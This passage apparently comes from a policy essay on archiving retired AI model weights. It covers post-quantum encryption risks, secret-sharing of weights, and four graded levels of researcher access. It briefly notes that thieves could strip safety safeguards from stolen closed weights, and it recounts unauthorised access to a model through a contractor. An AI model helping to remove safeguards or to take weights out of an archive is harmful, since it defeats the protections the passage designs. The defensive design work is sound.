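Encryption also becomes less secure over time. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that, while testing unreleased models, both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. He advised treating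 anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves as needing replacement.

Those two methods mostly protect keys and signatures as they travel across the internet. An archive would encrypt the weights themselves with a different kind of cipher, such as AES, and nothing published so far suggests that AES is affected. The main risk would be in sending the shares to their holders. Tsai also quotes a National Security Agency warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. Someone who recorded two shares in transit in 2026 could perhaps decrypt them in 2030, then open any copy of the model they had stolen. Carrying the shares by hand would prevent this, and as far as anyone knows, the newer standards would too.

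Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that being able to change algorithms matters more than trusting any one of them. This is good advice for copies an archive still controls, because it can decrypt them and encrypt them again, but it can't do this for a stolen copy. A leaked encrypted file therefore stays secret only until someone can break its encryption, and the archive can't know when that will be. This may be acceptable for most retired models, since their secrets will probably be worthless in twenty years.

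Faster computers won't weaken Shamir's method itself, because a single share contains no information about the secret. An archive could use the method to divide the weights instead of the key. It would cut the file into small blocks, treat each as a number, and give each of three sites one share of every block. Each share is as large as the original block, so a 2-terabyte model would take up 6 terabytes, the same as three ordinary copies. A thief who took everything at one site would have only meaningless numbers. But the model would survive the loss of only one site, while three ordinary copies would survive the loss of two. The archive would also need a genuinely random number for every block, and it would have to move 2 terabytes between sites to bring a model back into use. This looks like the better choice for a few sensitive models that nobody expects to run often.

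### Four levels of access

Software Heritage's *Archive content policy* opens the collection to everyone, and the mirror charter requires mirrors to offer fair and non-discriminatory access. Anyone may read a program, but a researcher who wants the whole dataset must accept a code of conduct, declare possible ethical problems and agree not to redistribute it. Mirrors must also block AI companies' crawlers from copying everything. A model archive would need to grade access much more finely, because a single model can be more dangerous or valuable than the entire collection of public code.

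| Level | Who decides | Science it allows | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public download | The developer, through its licence or deposit agreement | Everything, including taking the model apart and retraining it | Nobody can take a copy back |
| Hosted use by approved researchers | A committee without developers' employees | Repeating experiments, trying new ones and, with permission, looking inside the model | Outsiders use a stolen account, or the committee favours famous universities |
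| Questions answered by the archive | The archive's staff, under published rules | Repeating a fixed test or checking a particular claim | Staff become a bottleneck and may censor awkward questions |
| Dark archive | The deposit agreement and the key holders | None until it opens | Files or keys decay unnoticed, or the opening never comes |

Public download is right for open-weight models, whose developers have already released the weights. For a closed-weight model, it should be the last form of access an archive allows, because many of the safeguards against harmful answers are in the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that someone who has the weights could remove these safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version. Giving copies only to trusted researchers is not safe either, as the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model showed.

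With hosted use, researchers work on the archive's computers and the weights stay there. Physically limiting the speed of the outgoing connection, an idea borrowed from the level 5 draft, makes this much safer. The 50 million word fragments of answers in the earlier recording example come to roughly 200 megabytes of text. At one megabit a second, sending them out would take under half an hour, while sending out a 2-terabyte model would take six months, giving the archive plenty of time to notice the transfer. Scientists who study a model's inner workings produce far more data than those answers contain, so they would have to analyse it on the archive's machines and take away only the results.

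The limit doesn't help if someone unauthorised is asking the questions. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes an incident in April 2026 in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. An archive with hundreds of approved researchers would have hundreds of accounts that could be misused in the same way. It should make each account expire when the project ends and block any whose requests suddenly go far beyond what the application described. These checks would also help enforce the mandate's limits on commercial use.

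If archive staff run the model for them, researchers need no accounts. They send in their prompts and settings and get back the answers. The hospital researcher who suspects a retired model of giving dangerous advice about drug doses could send 500 test cases and get everything needed for a paper. A psychologist exploring how the same model reasons would find this frustrating, because each answer suggests another question and each round might take a week. Applicants also have to reveal their questions. A lawyer preparing a case against the developer may not want to, so the archive would need a strict rule against telling depositors what people have asked. This level suits sensitive models and the many old ones that cost too much to keep running.

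A dark archive is the safest of the four against theft, but also the most likely to fail unnoticed, because no researchers are using the models regularly and would report one that stopped working. The archive can check the encrypted files against their fingerprints without opening them, but only the test at deposit can reveal a missing part. It should also keep old chips, or software that imitates them, because a model opened in 2046 may need hardware that nobody makes any more.

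Internet Archive Switzerland rejected dark archives on the principle that history should not be hidden, which makes sense for endangered records. When a regime is burning an archive, a copy the victims can read helps them much more than a hidden one, and publishing the papers gives the archive's enemies less reason to attack the copy. Closed weights are different because an archive that refused to seal them would usually receive no deposit at all. The developer would keep its only copy private or delete it.

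The principle is still a useful warning against sealing things indefinitely. The United States keeps individual census records closed for 72 years and then opens them, so people can answer honestly and historians know when they will get access. Every sealed model should also have a set date, probably five or ten years after its retirement, when it moves to answered questions or hosted use unless the committee publishes a reason to keep it closed. Any extension should last at most two years. A model sealed because it could help someone build a weapon should instead stay closed until the outside panel agrees to open it.
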